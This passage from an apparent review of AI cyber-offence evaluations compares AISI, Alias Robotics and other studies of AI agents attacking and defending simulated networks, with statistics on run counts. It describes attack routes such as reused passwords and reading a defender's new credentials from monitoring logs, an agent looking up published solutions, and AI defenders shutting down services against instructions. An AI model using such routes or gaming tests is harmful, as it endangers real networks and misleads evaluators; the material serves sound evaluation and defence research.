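The goal was also narrow. The models had to gain control of a domain, which would let an intruder do a great deal of harm, but they did not have to find valuable research, copy it out, stay in the network for weeks or disrupt the company's work. The result is therefore evidence about gaining control, and only weak evidence about whether the models could complete a theft or an act of sabotage.

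AISI considers the scores a minimum because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model might improve them. Success was already at 100%, so on this network such help could only make the attacks faster or cheaper, but it might let a model solve a harder one. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Irregular and the meaning of "hardened"

Three months before AISI published its result, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could consistently discover and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets. Irregular concluded that attackers with the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI then reported that the same model had compromised a hardened network in all 11 completed runs.

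The two statements probably do not contradict each other. AISI calls its own network hardened because it had many good defences, compared with the weak ones of The Last Ones. It also had a router error, older software and an important Windows protection switched off, so few people would call it fully hardened. Irregular's sentence follows a remark about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which suggests that its targets were particular systems whose software the model had to break.

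An attacker can compromise a network of well-protected programs without breaking any of them in the ordinary sense, for example by combining a permission on one server with a login from another and a service that trusts both. So a model that fails against a single hardened program could still succeed against a network of them. Differences in time and token budgets could also contribute to such a difference in results, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than 40 hours on Zero Energy.

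OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for classifying dangerous capabilities. A model reaches Critical, the top level for cyber security, if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Irregular's negative finding relates mostly to the first criterion and Zero Energy to the second.

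AISI says that its results support OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models are at the Critical level. The evidence fits some parts of OpenAI's definition better than others. The models received only an objective, and AISI saw them devise new techniques. It is less clear whether they carried out a complete attack, because the router error meant they didn't have to break into the network themselves. Whether the target counts as hardened depends on how the word is interpreted, since OpenAI's definition doesn't list the required defences.

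Without such a list, the meaning of "hardened" can become circular. If a model gets into a network, a sceptic can always say that the network had a weakness and so was not fully hardened, and no result could show that a model can defeat a hardened target. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the list of defences before the test, including the date of the latest updates, the active Windows protections and who responds to alerts. A run of GPT-6 Astra on a corrected Zero Energy, with current software and virtualization-based security switched on, would come closer to testing Irregular's conclusion at the level of a network.

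### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, gave the official British interpretation on the same day in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He called the result a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

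Haigh still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, because Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, given the practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. That comparison rests on the agency's experience, since the test included no real company. The claim is still plausible, because "some share" is modest and much older models found serious weaknesses at Stanford. Its weakness is that it treats security as a single scale, when a company may have worse passwords than Zero Energy but also a team that would notice the intruder within an hour.

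Haigh also expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. A developer's safeguards offer little protection once anybody can run and modify a model. AISI's July comparison put the gap at four to seven months, and seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release is April 2027. Downloadable models may take somewhat longer to manage whole networks, since GLM-5.2 did worse on The Last Ones than on AISI's narrow tasks, but a few extra months would still leave the date in 2027.

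The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It recommends taking unnecessary services off the internet, fixing vulnerabilities within hours, protecting administrators' accounts, removing equipment that nobody can patch or monitor, and watching continuously for intruders. Haigh acknowledges that these measures aren't new but says they have become urgent.

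Zero Energy already had some of these protections, including a separate workstation for administrators, but the models still took over the research domain. These protections are evidently not enough by themselves against an attacker who has these models and a connection to the internal network. The test doesn't show whether continuous monitoring and rapid response would have helped, because nobody was doing either on the range.

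## Dynamic Cyber Ranges: the same networks with and without AI defenders

Zero Energy's endpoint protection could block a suspicious program, but nobody read its alerts or disconnected a machine. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran an AI attacker alone on several networks, then ran it again on some of them against AI defenders that could change passwords, close connections and block the intruder. Six of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and three at CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks for military and government exercises.

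The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 in Alias Robotics' own scaffold. It could run any command and started with an entry address but no network map. The only one of Tung and colleagues' complaints that applies is the one about black-box tools, since some of the networks use Active Directory and others do not.

### The attacker alone

The researchers began with two training labs from Hack The Box. On the smaller one, which has two Windows machines, Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in 77 minutes. On the larger one, with 15 machines, Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags in about eight hours. In another run it captured 19, but the researchers found from the logs that it had looked up published solutions, and they accepted only 14.

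Dynamic Cyber Ranges then used eight of the MHBench networks built for Incalmo, with 2 to 30 hosts, and put a flag in the administrator's folder on each target machine. In 60-minute sessions, Opus 4.6 took 67 of the 164 flags (41%). It took every flag on four small and medium-sized networks, 8 of 25 on a star network and 20 of 30 on Enterprise A. It probably did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had without the Incalmo toolkit, though the two tests were scored differently and used partly different networks. The 41% also reflects the one-hour limit, because the largest networks hold the most flags.

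The last two networks were professional ranges from CYBER RANGES. One represents a technology company, with about 20 hosts in seven compartments and an Active Directory domain. In just over four hours, the attacker took over 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered. It exploited no software flaws, relying only on default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools. The other range is a military exercise with about 15 hosts, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency that each have their own Active Directory forest. The attacker took control of both forests but needed about 48 hours over several sessions.

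### One defender, many defenders or a manager

Dynamic Cyber Ranges tested three ways of placing AI defenders on two MHBench networks. The first put a single defender on a host the attacker was likely to pass through, the second put a defender on every host, and the third used a manager with administrator access to all the hosts. Opus 4.6 was the attacker throughout. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics developed for organisations that cannot send data to an outside provider.

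| Defence | Flags taken, 6 hosts | Flags taken, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One host defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every host | 0 | 0 |
| One manager for all hosts | 0 | 0 |

The study's introduction describes both drops as 100% to 0%, but on the larger network the attacker never reached more than two thirds of the flags.

Defending one host achieved little on the 30-host network because the network has ten web servers with the same flaw. The defender of one web server closed it off so completely that it locked itself out, and the attacker used the other nine. Another defender guarded a database that the attacker never got near. In one run the attacker took 21 flags, one more than with no defender, so differences of a flag or two are probably due to chance.

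The manager succeeded because it was faster than the attacker. Defenders finished closing off the hosts in 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker had needed 22 to 29 minutes to take its first flag when there were no defenders. With Opus 4.6, the manager cost $1.31 on the 30-host network, compared with $63 for thirty separate defenders.

However, the defenders of the 30-host network got this result by setting every machine's firewall to refuse connections by default. According to the researchers, this made every server unreachable, although the defenders had been told not to break the services. The score counts only flags, so a defender that shuts down the whole network gets full marks, even though a real company's customers could no longer open its website. The zeros show that an AI agent with administrator access can lock down a network quickly. To test whether it can defend a working network,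 the evaluators would need to simulate customers and employees and count their failed connections against the defender.

### Defenders on the professional ranges

On the professional ranges the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Range | Defender | Duration | Hosts taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
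| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None, several sessions | about 48 h | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The 16 hosts on the military range include some that belonged to a simulated earlier intruder.

On the company range, the researchers report a 45% drop in compromised hosts with the defender, from 11 to 6. But the attacker also compromised six hosts in its first undefended session, when several workstations crashed, so the drop is no larger than the difference between two undefended sessions. The defended attack took almost three times as long, which is better evidence that the defender helped.

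The attacker still won control of the domain. The defender had changed every domain password but left the default passwords on the network monitoring software. The attacker logged in to that software, found the defender's commands in its records and read a domain administrator's new password there. With alias2-mini as defender, the attacker did as well as it had with no defender. Alias2-mini noticed suspicious connections within about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it changed no domain passwords and locked itself out after four hours.

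The result on the military range looks much more decisive. The Opus 4.6 defender removed malware left by the simulated earlier break-in and tightened both outer firewalls. It detected the attacker 32 minutes after the first scan and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block.

Two things weaken the comparison. The defended run ended after seven hours, but the attacker had needed about 48 hours to take over this range undefended, and took only three hosts in its first undefended session of about four hours. The alias2-mini run also suggests that the network's existing security provided much of the protection. This defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached, yet the attacker took nothing. The researchers credit strong passwords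 and limits on login attempts that were already in place. A fairer test would include several seven-hour undefended sessions, each starting afresh.

### Twenty more defended runs

The study has one defended run for each combination of network, defender and placement, and the researchers acknowledge that single runs are not enough. In June 2026, largely the same team published *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the two professional ranges. They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five known state-backed hacking groups and ran each imitation once against each of the two defender models on each range, for a total of 20 runs.

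The researchers scored all ten runs on the company range as attacker wins. On the military range, they scored nine as successful defences and one as a draw. They conclude that only the network's layout decided the outcome, since neither the imitated group nor the defender's model changed it.

That conclusion depends on reducing each run to a win or a loss. On the company range, the attackers took over 2 to 8 hosts against Opus 4.6 (4.6 on average) and 6 to 12 against alias2-mini (9.8 on average). All five imitations did better against the smaller model, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the choice of defender made no difference. The better defender did limit the damage, and in at least one run it confined the intruder to the two firewalls.

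Similar results also receive different classifications. Balassone and colleagues define an attacker's win as controlling the domain or taking at least three hosts by lateral movement. The attacker confined to the two firewalls met neither condition but is classified as a winner. On the military range, an attacker that took two hosts after the defender's session had ended is classified as a loser.

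One AI defender left a readable password in a script meant to protect the workstations, and another itself caused five incidents through overly strict settings. In eight of the ten runs on the company range, attackers took over the program that defenders use to manage and inspect the machines, and ran their own commands through it. An AI defender with access to everything needs powerful tools, which the attacker can use too.

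### What the defenders knew

The defenders on the professional ranges had a map of the network, administrator passwords for the hosts and access to all the monitoring, while the attacker worked black-box. On MHBench the defenders had administrator access and started at about the same time as the attacker, but they did not know which flaws it would use.

Much of this is realistic, since a company knows its own network and has had years to secure it, but the warning is less realistic. The MHBench defenders knew from their instructions that an attack was about to start, so they could close everything and treat unfamiliar activity as hostile. A real security team has to notice an intruder among the activity of ordinary employees, without warning. *ZERO-APT* (2026) describes a test that varies whether the logs contain normal activity and whether the defender has information about the attacker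 in advance.

Current models may be much worse at detecting intruders than at hardening systems against them. The Indian Express' *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* reports a test by the security company Simbian in which 11 models searched 75,000 to 135,000 log entries for signs of an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but identified only 4% to 5% of the malicious events, and no model found all of them in any of 859 runs. The article's main source is the chief executive of Simbian, which had an interest in a striking result. Still, the test gave the models no hints, whereas the defenders in the Alias Robotics study knew they would be attacked.

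### Noisy attackers

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the attacker standing instructions to scan slowly, blend in with normal traffic and stop for days if it suspected that somebody had noticed. Instead, it sent thousands of password guesses and set off thousands of alerts. The researchers conclude that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders detect attacks. The hour-long sessions also made stealth nearly impossible, because an attacker that followed the advice to take over one or two machines a day would capture almost nothing in that time.

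The attackers imitating real hacking groups were no stealthier in the follow-up, although several of those groups are known for evading detection. Three of the 20 attackers nevertheless went undetected throughout, and one of them took over the whole company domain in 84 minutes while an Opus 4.6 defender was active.

Some automatic monitoring misses even an agent that makes no particular effort to hide. When AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity as a security event. Better products can stop an attack altogether. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), Prinos and Brush of Horizon3 ran the company's NodeZero on an eight-host version of GOAD protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, which can block accounts and isolate machines automatically. In early trials, Defender cut off the attacks so soon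 that several tests in a row produced almost no data, and the researchers had to clear its accumulated alerts between runs.

A commercial defence of this kind is hard to use in a benchmark because its behaviour can change even when its settings don't. Under identical settings, Microsoft's product recorded 111 containment events in one test and 991 in another two days later, so a single test could have made it look either weak or strong. Prinos and Brush also found that the product contained essentially only the account NodeZero had started from, and left alone the others that NodeZero used.

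### The researchers' commercial interests

The study declares no competing interests, but both companies benefit from its conclusions. Organisations have a reason to buy ranges with active defenders if ordinary ranges no longer challenge AI attackers, and a reason to use alias2-mini if a small model can defend a network. Alias Robotics cites the study to promote its approach in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, which says the company's automated defender cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55% and achieved total prevention in "multiple military-grade configurations". The study contains one military scenario with two defended runs, and the defender contributed little in one of them.

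The 0% to 55% figures come from the study's summary. The upper figure appears to come from the company range, where six of the eleven hosts is 55%. The summary leaves out the MHBench runs with one defended host, in which the attacker still took 60% to 70% of the flags, and the alias2-mini run on the company range, in which the attacker took as many hosts as before. The study's tables include all these results, even the failures of the researchers' own model, so a reader can use them to correct the summary.

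### Whether undefended ranges overstate the threat

A score from an undefended range overstates what an AI attacker could do against a company with an alert security team. On the same network, the same attacker captured 20 flags without AI defenders and none with them. An undefended range is still the appropriate test for weakly defended networks.

The evidence does not support treating scores from undefended ranges as generally too high. The attacker beat the defenders in nearly every run on the company range, although the defenders had a head start and full access. The defenders' complete successes came on small networks that they could close and on a military range that had already slowed the attacker down. Most companies don't have an agent with administrator access to every machine waiting for an attack. An undefended range can even understate the threat, for example when a session ends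 after an hour while the attacker is still making progress.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain useful as models improve, because attackers and defenders both benefit from the same progress. This would keep the test from becoming too easy, but its scores would be a poor measure of the threat. If both sides improve equally, the score stays the same while attackers become more dangerous to every company that has not updated its defences. Evaluators could solve this by testing each new attacker against both the newest defender and a reference version that stays unchanged.

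### Built-in security controls

Better security settings can also hinder an attacker even when nobody is watching. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much. The benchmark tests persistence, an intruder's ability to keep access to a compromised computer. The AI agent starts with limited access to a host and has to set up a lasting way back in. The evaluators then revoke the original login, restart services or reboot the host, and check whether the agent can still get in. An attempt fails if it damages the host's legitimate work, a kind of check that MHBench did not apply to its defenders.

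For 128 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues compared agents' success with the system's own security controls switched off and on. These controls include rules that accept only digitally signed software and policies that decide what may run on a group of servers. Each agent had three attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Controls off | Controls on |
|---|---|---|
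| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.6% | 10.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% |

The controls cut each model's successes by 67% to 74%. This is much firmer evidence than a single defended run on a range, because the experiment covered 128 tasks and five models and changed only the controls. Chen and colleagues call it a test of active defence, but the controls are fixed settings that do not detect intruders or adapt to repeated attempts.

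Some of the drop may come from tasks that became impossible. The researchers confirmed that each of the 203 core tasks has a solution, but a control that works perfectly could leave an attacker no way to succeed. The benchmark also tests one stage of an attack in isolation. In a separate set of 65 tasks without the added controls, which required persistence on hosts reachable only through other machines, the models succeeded on 10.8% to 29.2%.

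When a control blocked them, the models mostly repeated the same command with small changes, as if they had made a typing error. Newer models may not have this weakness. The five models that Chen and colleagues tested do not include the two Astra models, which found ways around Zero Energy's defences when GPT-5.6 Sol could not. The 13.3% is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest attackers of late 2026 would achieve against the same controls.

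### The newest models and live defenders

No published evaluation appears to have put the strongest models of late 2026 against live defenders on a company network. Both Alias Robotics studies used Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones. Zero Energy had no live defenders. Defenders faced AI agents at CIDeX in November, but that was a training exercise and did not measure the agents. Armadin's account of its test against another firm's security team is a promotional announcement.

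机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese article about 466 matches between AI agents, opens with the objection that models earn most of their high security scores without an opponent. Such matches can rank agents, but a company also needs to know how often an attacker would get through its own defences.

Better models could shift the balance toward attackers or defenders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at hiding, so a competent defender might still notice it. A defender running on the same model might also avoid the errors that led Opus 4.6 to lose the company domain, such as leaving default passwords on the monitoring software.

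Zero Energy would suit such a test because GPT-6.2 Astra never failed there without defenders, so even a few runs with defenders would be informative. If its true success rate without defenders were only 78%, it would fail four times in a row about 0.2% of the time (0.22^4), so four failures against a live defender would be hard to attribute to chance. The evaluators would have to check that the company's services still worked at the end of each run.

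## How scope, action set and scoring limit what each result shows

The table compares the seven evaluations, which differ in almost every respect, including whether anyone was defending. The AEGIS column also covers the two black-box tools that Tung and colleagues ran on the same network.

| | Cochise | Incalmo | AEGIS | ARTEMIS | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | Dynamic Cyber Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
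| Hosts | 5 | 22 to 50 in each of 40 networks | 46 | About 8,000 | About 20 | Small network | 2 to 30 on MHBench, about 15 and 20 on two professional ranges |
| Active Directory | All | None | Part | Almost none | Part at most | Most | None on MHBench, present on both professional ranges |
| Start | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside, with a student login | Inside | In effect inside, without a login | An entry address |
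| Actions | Any command | Five tasks | Tested exploits (black-box tools: any command) | Any command | Any command | Any command | Any command |
| Knowledge supplied | Addresses, likely user names, tips on tools | Usually a range of addresses | Full access (black-box tools: very little) | Permitted subnets | The goal | The goal | The entry address |
| Planted path | Many planted weaknesses | Yes | Built for an exercise | No | Yes, 32 steps | No | Yes on MHBench |
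| Defenders | Microsoft Defender on four servers | None | None during the tool tests | IT staff stood aside | None | Endpoint protection only | None, then AI agents |
| Score | Accounts, later domains | Any asset in any of five trials | Furthest stage, participants' ratings | Points for severity and difficulty | Steps completed | Goal reached or not | Flags or hosts taken |
| Runs | 6 per set-up, later 5 | 5 per network | 3 per black-box tool | 1 per set-up | Usually 10 per model | 12 and 11 completed | 1 per combination |

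Tung and colleagues' January 2026 criticism concerns the rows on Active Directory, actions and knowledge. Whether the tests include defenders, how they are scored and how many runs they use limit the conclusions at least as much. Tung and colleagues' own comparison used three runs per tool and no defenders.

Results from separate studies are hard to combine into evidence about a mixed network. Cochise did well on a network that is all Active Directory, and Incalmo on networks with none, but they are different tools and their developers mostly ran them with different models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran one scaffold with one model on both kinds of network, and it made progress on both, which is better evidence of a general skill than a high score on one kind. Their results don't show which kind was harder for the tool, because the MHBench sessions ended after an hour and the sessions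 on the professional ranges had no time limit.

### Choices that raise a score and choices that lower it

| Design choice | Conclusion it blocks | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted path | How often the tool would find a way through a network that nobody built to be beaten | Up |
| Start inside the network | Whether the tool could get in from the internet | Up |
| Supplied hints | Whether the tool could find the same information itself | Up |
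| Public solutions | How the tool would do on an unfamiliar network | Up |
| No defenders | Whether the tool would get past a security team | Up |
| Exploit library that fits the network | Whether the model could find or write the exploits | Up |
| Fixed actions that don't fit the network | Whether the model could succeed with free commands | Down |
| Short time limit or small token budget | Whether the tool had reached the limit of its ability | Down |
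| Weak scaffold | Whether the model itself lacks the ability | Down |
| Model refuses the task | Whether the model could do it if it cooperated | Down |
| Only one kind of network | Whether the skill carries over to other kinds | Either way |

Researchers have measured few of these effects, so a reader can't adjust a score to account for most of them. In the 2025 Cochise runs, the list of user names helped the models and the two-hour limit held them back, but nobody knows which effect was larger.

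A failure is the strongest evidence of inability when nearly all the test conditions favoured the tool. Claude Opus 4.6 did not finish The Last Ones in ten runs, although it started inside the network, a route to the goal existed, nobody interfered and it had 100 million tokens. This is good evidence that the model, with the same simple scaffold, would not have completed a similar attack on a real company. Cochise's failure to enter the CIDeX network is much weaker evidence of inability, because its developers had not designed it to start outside a network and the runs ended early.

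A success is most informative when the tool had little help. On Zero Energy, the models had no planted path, hints or published solution, which removes three of the main reasons to distrust a high score. The main remaining reasons to doubt the result are that the models had an easier start than AISI intended and faced no human opponents.

Hints do not always help. Peng and colleagues removed the reference libraries from six penetration-testing tools, and three then scored clearly higher. One rose from 42 to 57 and another from 83 to 90. The libraries had often returned material that did not match the target, so the tools pursued the wrong weakness.

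They also removed some of one agent's tools, and its score hardly changed, because it wrote Python programs to do the missing work. Removing tools therefore restricts an agent much less than giving it a closed list of actions. An agent that can still write and run code can replace many of the missing tools, while Incalmo's planner is limited to the tasks its developers provide.

### What the scores leave out

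Each score also leaves something out. The points that Lin and colleagues awarded do not account for chains of weaknesses, and the Success metric that Singer and colleagues use does not account for unreliable attacks. A count of stolen flags omits blocked customers, and the score on Zero Energy omits unfinished attacks.

Partial credit recovers some of this information. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) divided ten single-machine challenges into checkpoints taken from published solutions, such as recovering a password or getting a first session on the machine. In preliminary tests no agent took full control of any machine, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given every model zero. With checkpoints, the best of ten models averaged 35%, and the agents did worst where they had to discover something unusual. The 35% probably understates what AI could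 do at the time, because a price limit excluded the most expensive models.

A language model assigned the checkpoints from summaries of the logs, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of human raters before relying on it. Automating this step makes partial credit practical for many runs. However, the method assumes that each challenge has one solution, which was true of these ten machines but not of GOAD or most company networks.

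### How much a few runs can show

Most of the seven evaluations use ten or fewer runs per model. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65%, so any true success rate in that range fits the result reasonably well.

The calculation is simpler when every run ends the same way. If all n runs succeed, the lowest rate L that fits is the solution of Lⁿ = 0.025. If all n fail, the highest rate U that fits is the solution of (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.025. Twelve successes in 12 runs therefore fit any rate above about 74%, and no successes in three runs fit any rate up to 71%. (A one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% at the low end, would be 78% for the 12 successes.)

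| Result | Successes | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint, finishes The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint, finishes The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cochise captures all three GOAD domains | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 steals data from the Equifax copy with free commands | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
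| Cochise gets into the CIDeX network | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |

Five runs with mixed results rule out few possible success rates. Evaluators need about 100 runs to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points, and 36 failures in a row to show that a tool succeeds less than 10% of the time.

Comparisons between tools can also rest on too few runs. At CIDeX, OpenHands gained access to a first machine in all three of its runs and Cochise in none of its three. If the two tools were equally able and three of the six runs succeeded, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three were OpenHands runs.

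The uncertainty of an average depends on how much the runs vary. In five 2026 Cochise runs per model, Claude Opus 4.7 compromised an average of 37.8 accounts an hour and Gemini-3-Flash 15.8. If the results followed a bell curve, the uncertainty intervals would be about 13 to 63 for Opus and 6 to 26 for Gemini, so Opus's apparent lead could be partly or entirely due to chance.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of success, that the evaluators chose the number of runs in advance, and that no run is missing for a reason connected with its result. Real evaluations break these assumptions in small ways:

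- The chance of success can change between runs. Microsoft's defensive product responded very differently in two of Prinos and Brush's tests with identical settings.
- Happe and Cito continued their 2025 runs until two in a row produced nothing new, so the results helped to decide the sample size.
- The three CIDeX runs per tool stopped early, so the 71% applies to success within the 2 to 5.5 hours they lasted.
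- If the GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short counts as a failure, the lower limit for that model drops from 72% to 62%.

A larger limitation is that the intervals describe one model, in one scaffold, on one network. Twelve runs on Zero Energy show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable there, but they cover only one network. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened networks, one success on one network would be consistent with the model being able to take over anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of them. AISI did not pick it at random, so the uncertainty is greater still.

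MHBench is the only test set with enough networks to give a useful estimate of the success rate across networks. Success on 37 of its 40 networks is consistent with a true rate of 80% to 98%, but that range applies to networks built from the same limited set of weaknesses, not to company networks in general. AISI would learn more about hardened networks by running once on each of twelve different ones than by running twelve more times on Zero Energy, though it would also have to build the new networks.

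### What researchers usually do

Small samples are normal in this field. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers, published up to May 2025, on 18 AI attack tools. The median study ran each model five times. Every paper reported pass or fail, but only six tracked intermediate steps, and about half gave the limit on a run's length. Researchers always analysed their own tool's errors.

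Only two of the studies, the early versions of Cochise and Incalmo, tested movement across a network. None of the tests had a live opponent. Some of the test sets were impossible to rebuild. Among those that researchers made themselves, Happe and Cito found one that was public and three whose descriptions named only broad classes of attack.

They co-wrote several of the papers they reviewed, including the Cochise study, so they were not outside observers. They did apply their criteria to themselves, and criticise GOAD for its missing list of weaknesses. Their recommendations include the following:

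- Publish the test or its building instructions, with a full list of the weaknesses in it.
- Make names, passwords and file locations easy to change, and insert canaries, unique strings that can later reveal whether a model trained on the material.
- Include attacks with several dependent steps, and define each step by its result, not by the command that achieves it.
- Provide a human or automated baseline, with the settings needed to reproduce it.
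- Test a leading model, an open-weight one and, if feasible, one small enough to run on a desktop computer.
- Run each model at least five times, with a limit of at least 32 steps.
- Report success by model and by task, along with token use, cost and command errors.

Defining a step by its result matters because a newer model may use the successor of the program the designers expected, and a marking scheme based on the old program's name would miss the model's success. The advice also suits a network with several routes, where Happe and Cito warn that a single sequence of steps describes progress poorly.

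The two numerical recommendations are weaker than the rest because Happe and Cito took them from the averages in the papers they reviewed. They therefore reflect what researchers had been doing rather than what a reliable conclusion requires. Five runs are enough to notice that a tool is erratic but not to estimate how erratic it is. A limit of 32 steps may suit a single machine, but a model attacking The Last Ones has a budget that could cover well over a thousand steps.

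Four of the seven evaluations meet the five-run standard: Cochise, Incalmo, The Last Ones and Zero Energy. The other three include the test on Stanford's live network and the only test with live defenders. Money and time spent on making a test realistic can't be spent on repeating it. Happe and Cito wanted test networks with active opponents and thought the two network test beds were the best candidates for adding them. A year later, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to MHBench, but had the resources for only one run per combination.

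### From capability to risk

Even a precise success rate would not measure how much harm a tool is likely to cause. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers often treat a completed task as direct evidence of risk. They write that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. Someone who builds a benchmark has identified a hazard and done part of the work of estimating its frequency.

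The frequency also depends on whether attackers would want to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, list four reasons they might: the model cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise, or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people could become attackers.

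They give two examples of threats that researchers studied heavily and attackers apparently neglected. Language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Thousands of papers concern images altered mathematically to fool recognition software, but the two researchers found no documented case of criminals using such images to harm a working system.

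For a case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot and phrased them neutrally. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90% to 99% of them, and answered 33% to 55% correctly. When the request revealed the malicious purpose, the models complied 64% to 81% of the time, so the wording of a test alone can change its result substantially. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate because the help speeds up familiar techniques but doesn't let a beginner complete an attack or let an expert attack many more targets.

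That verdict applies to the chatbots of 2024. An agent that takes over a hardened network for a few hundred dollars without human guidance changes what an attack costs and how many targets one person can attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda anticipated this, and said that automated ransomware work after a break-in would worry them more. By late 2025, Lin and colleagues cited reports that state-backed and criminal groups were beginning to use AI in their operations.

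The framework is still useful for identifying what the seven evaluations don't measure. They give fairly good figures on cost but little evidence on avoiding detection, because only one had live defenders. They also give little evidence on how much expertise an attacker needs, because specialists set up every tool and AISI switched off the models' safeguards.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the main objection, which is that researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. They concede that their list of factors is incomplete but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. The objection looks stronger now than it did in February 2025, because successive models completed more steps of The Last Ones before any model finished the attack. A testing programme that waited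 for evidence of criminal use would have missed that trend.

### The case for narrow tests

A narrow test is cheap to repeat, which makes controlled experiments possible. Peng and colleagues' whole comparison cost a little over $2,500 in model fees, although people still had to read the logs. The experiments that removed reference libraries and tools were affordable because each task was a small, separate puzzle.

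Narrow tests also help locate specific failures. In one puzzle that Peng and colleagues studied closely, the tool had to recognise and exploit a known software flaw. In about 57% of attempts, it identified the flaw but could not produce a working attack. In another puzzle, which required combining several weaknesses, 83% of attempts stalled before the chain was complete. A developer can act on these results, but if the same two failures happened in the middle of a network attack, both might be scored as "did not reach the next machine".

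Incalmo's restriction to fixed tasks similarly makes its scores a good measure of planning, but a poor predictor of performance on real networks.

A genuine success on a narrow test is evidence that a capability exists, even in a small sample. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate as low as 0.3%, but it rules out a rate of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole data from the Equifax copy in two of five attempts without Incalmo, which showed that a model can carry out such an attack without the toolkit. An occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can retry without consequences. Evaluators must check that the tool did what it reported and did not recall the answer.

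A narrow test is weak evidence of general skill, but a success on one can still matter. A tool that takes over an Active Directory network whose passwords and layout it has never seen has a capability that could be used against most large companies. Failures on narrow tests are harder to interpret. A tool that fails at one puzzle might reach the same goal on a real network by another route, because few real networks have only one weakness.

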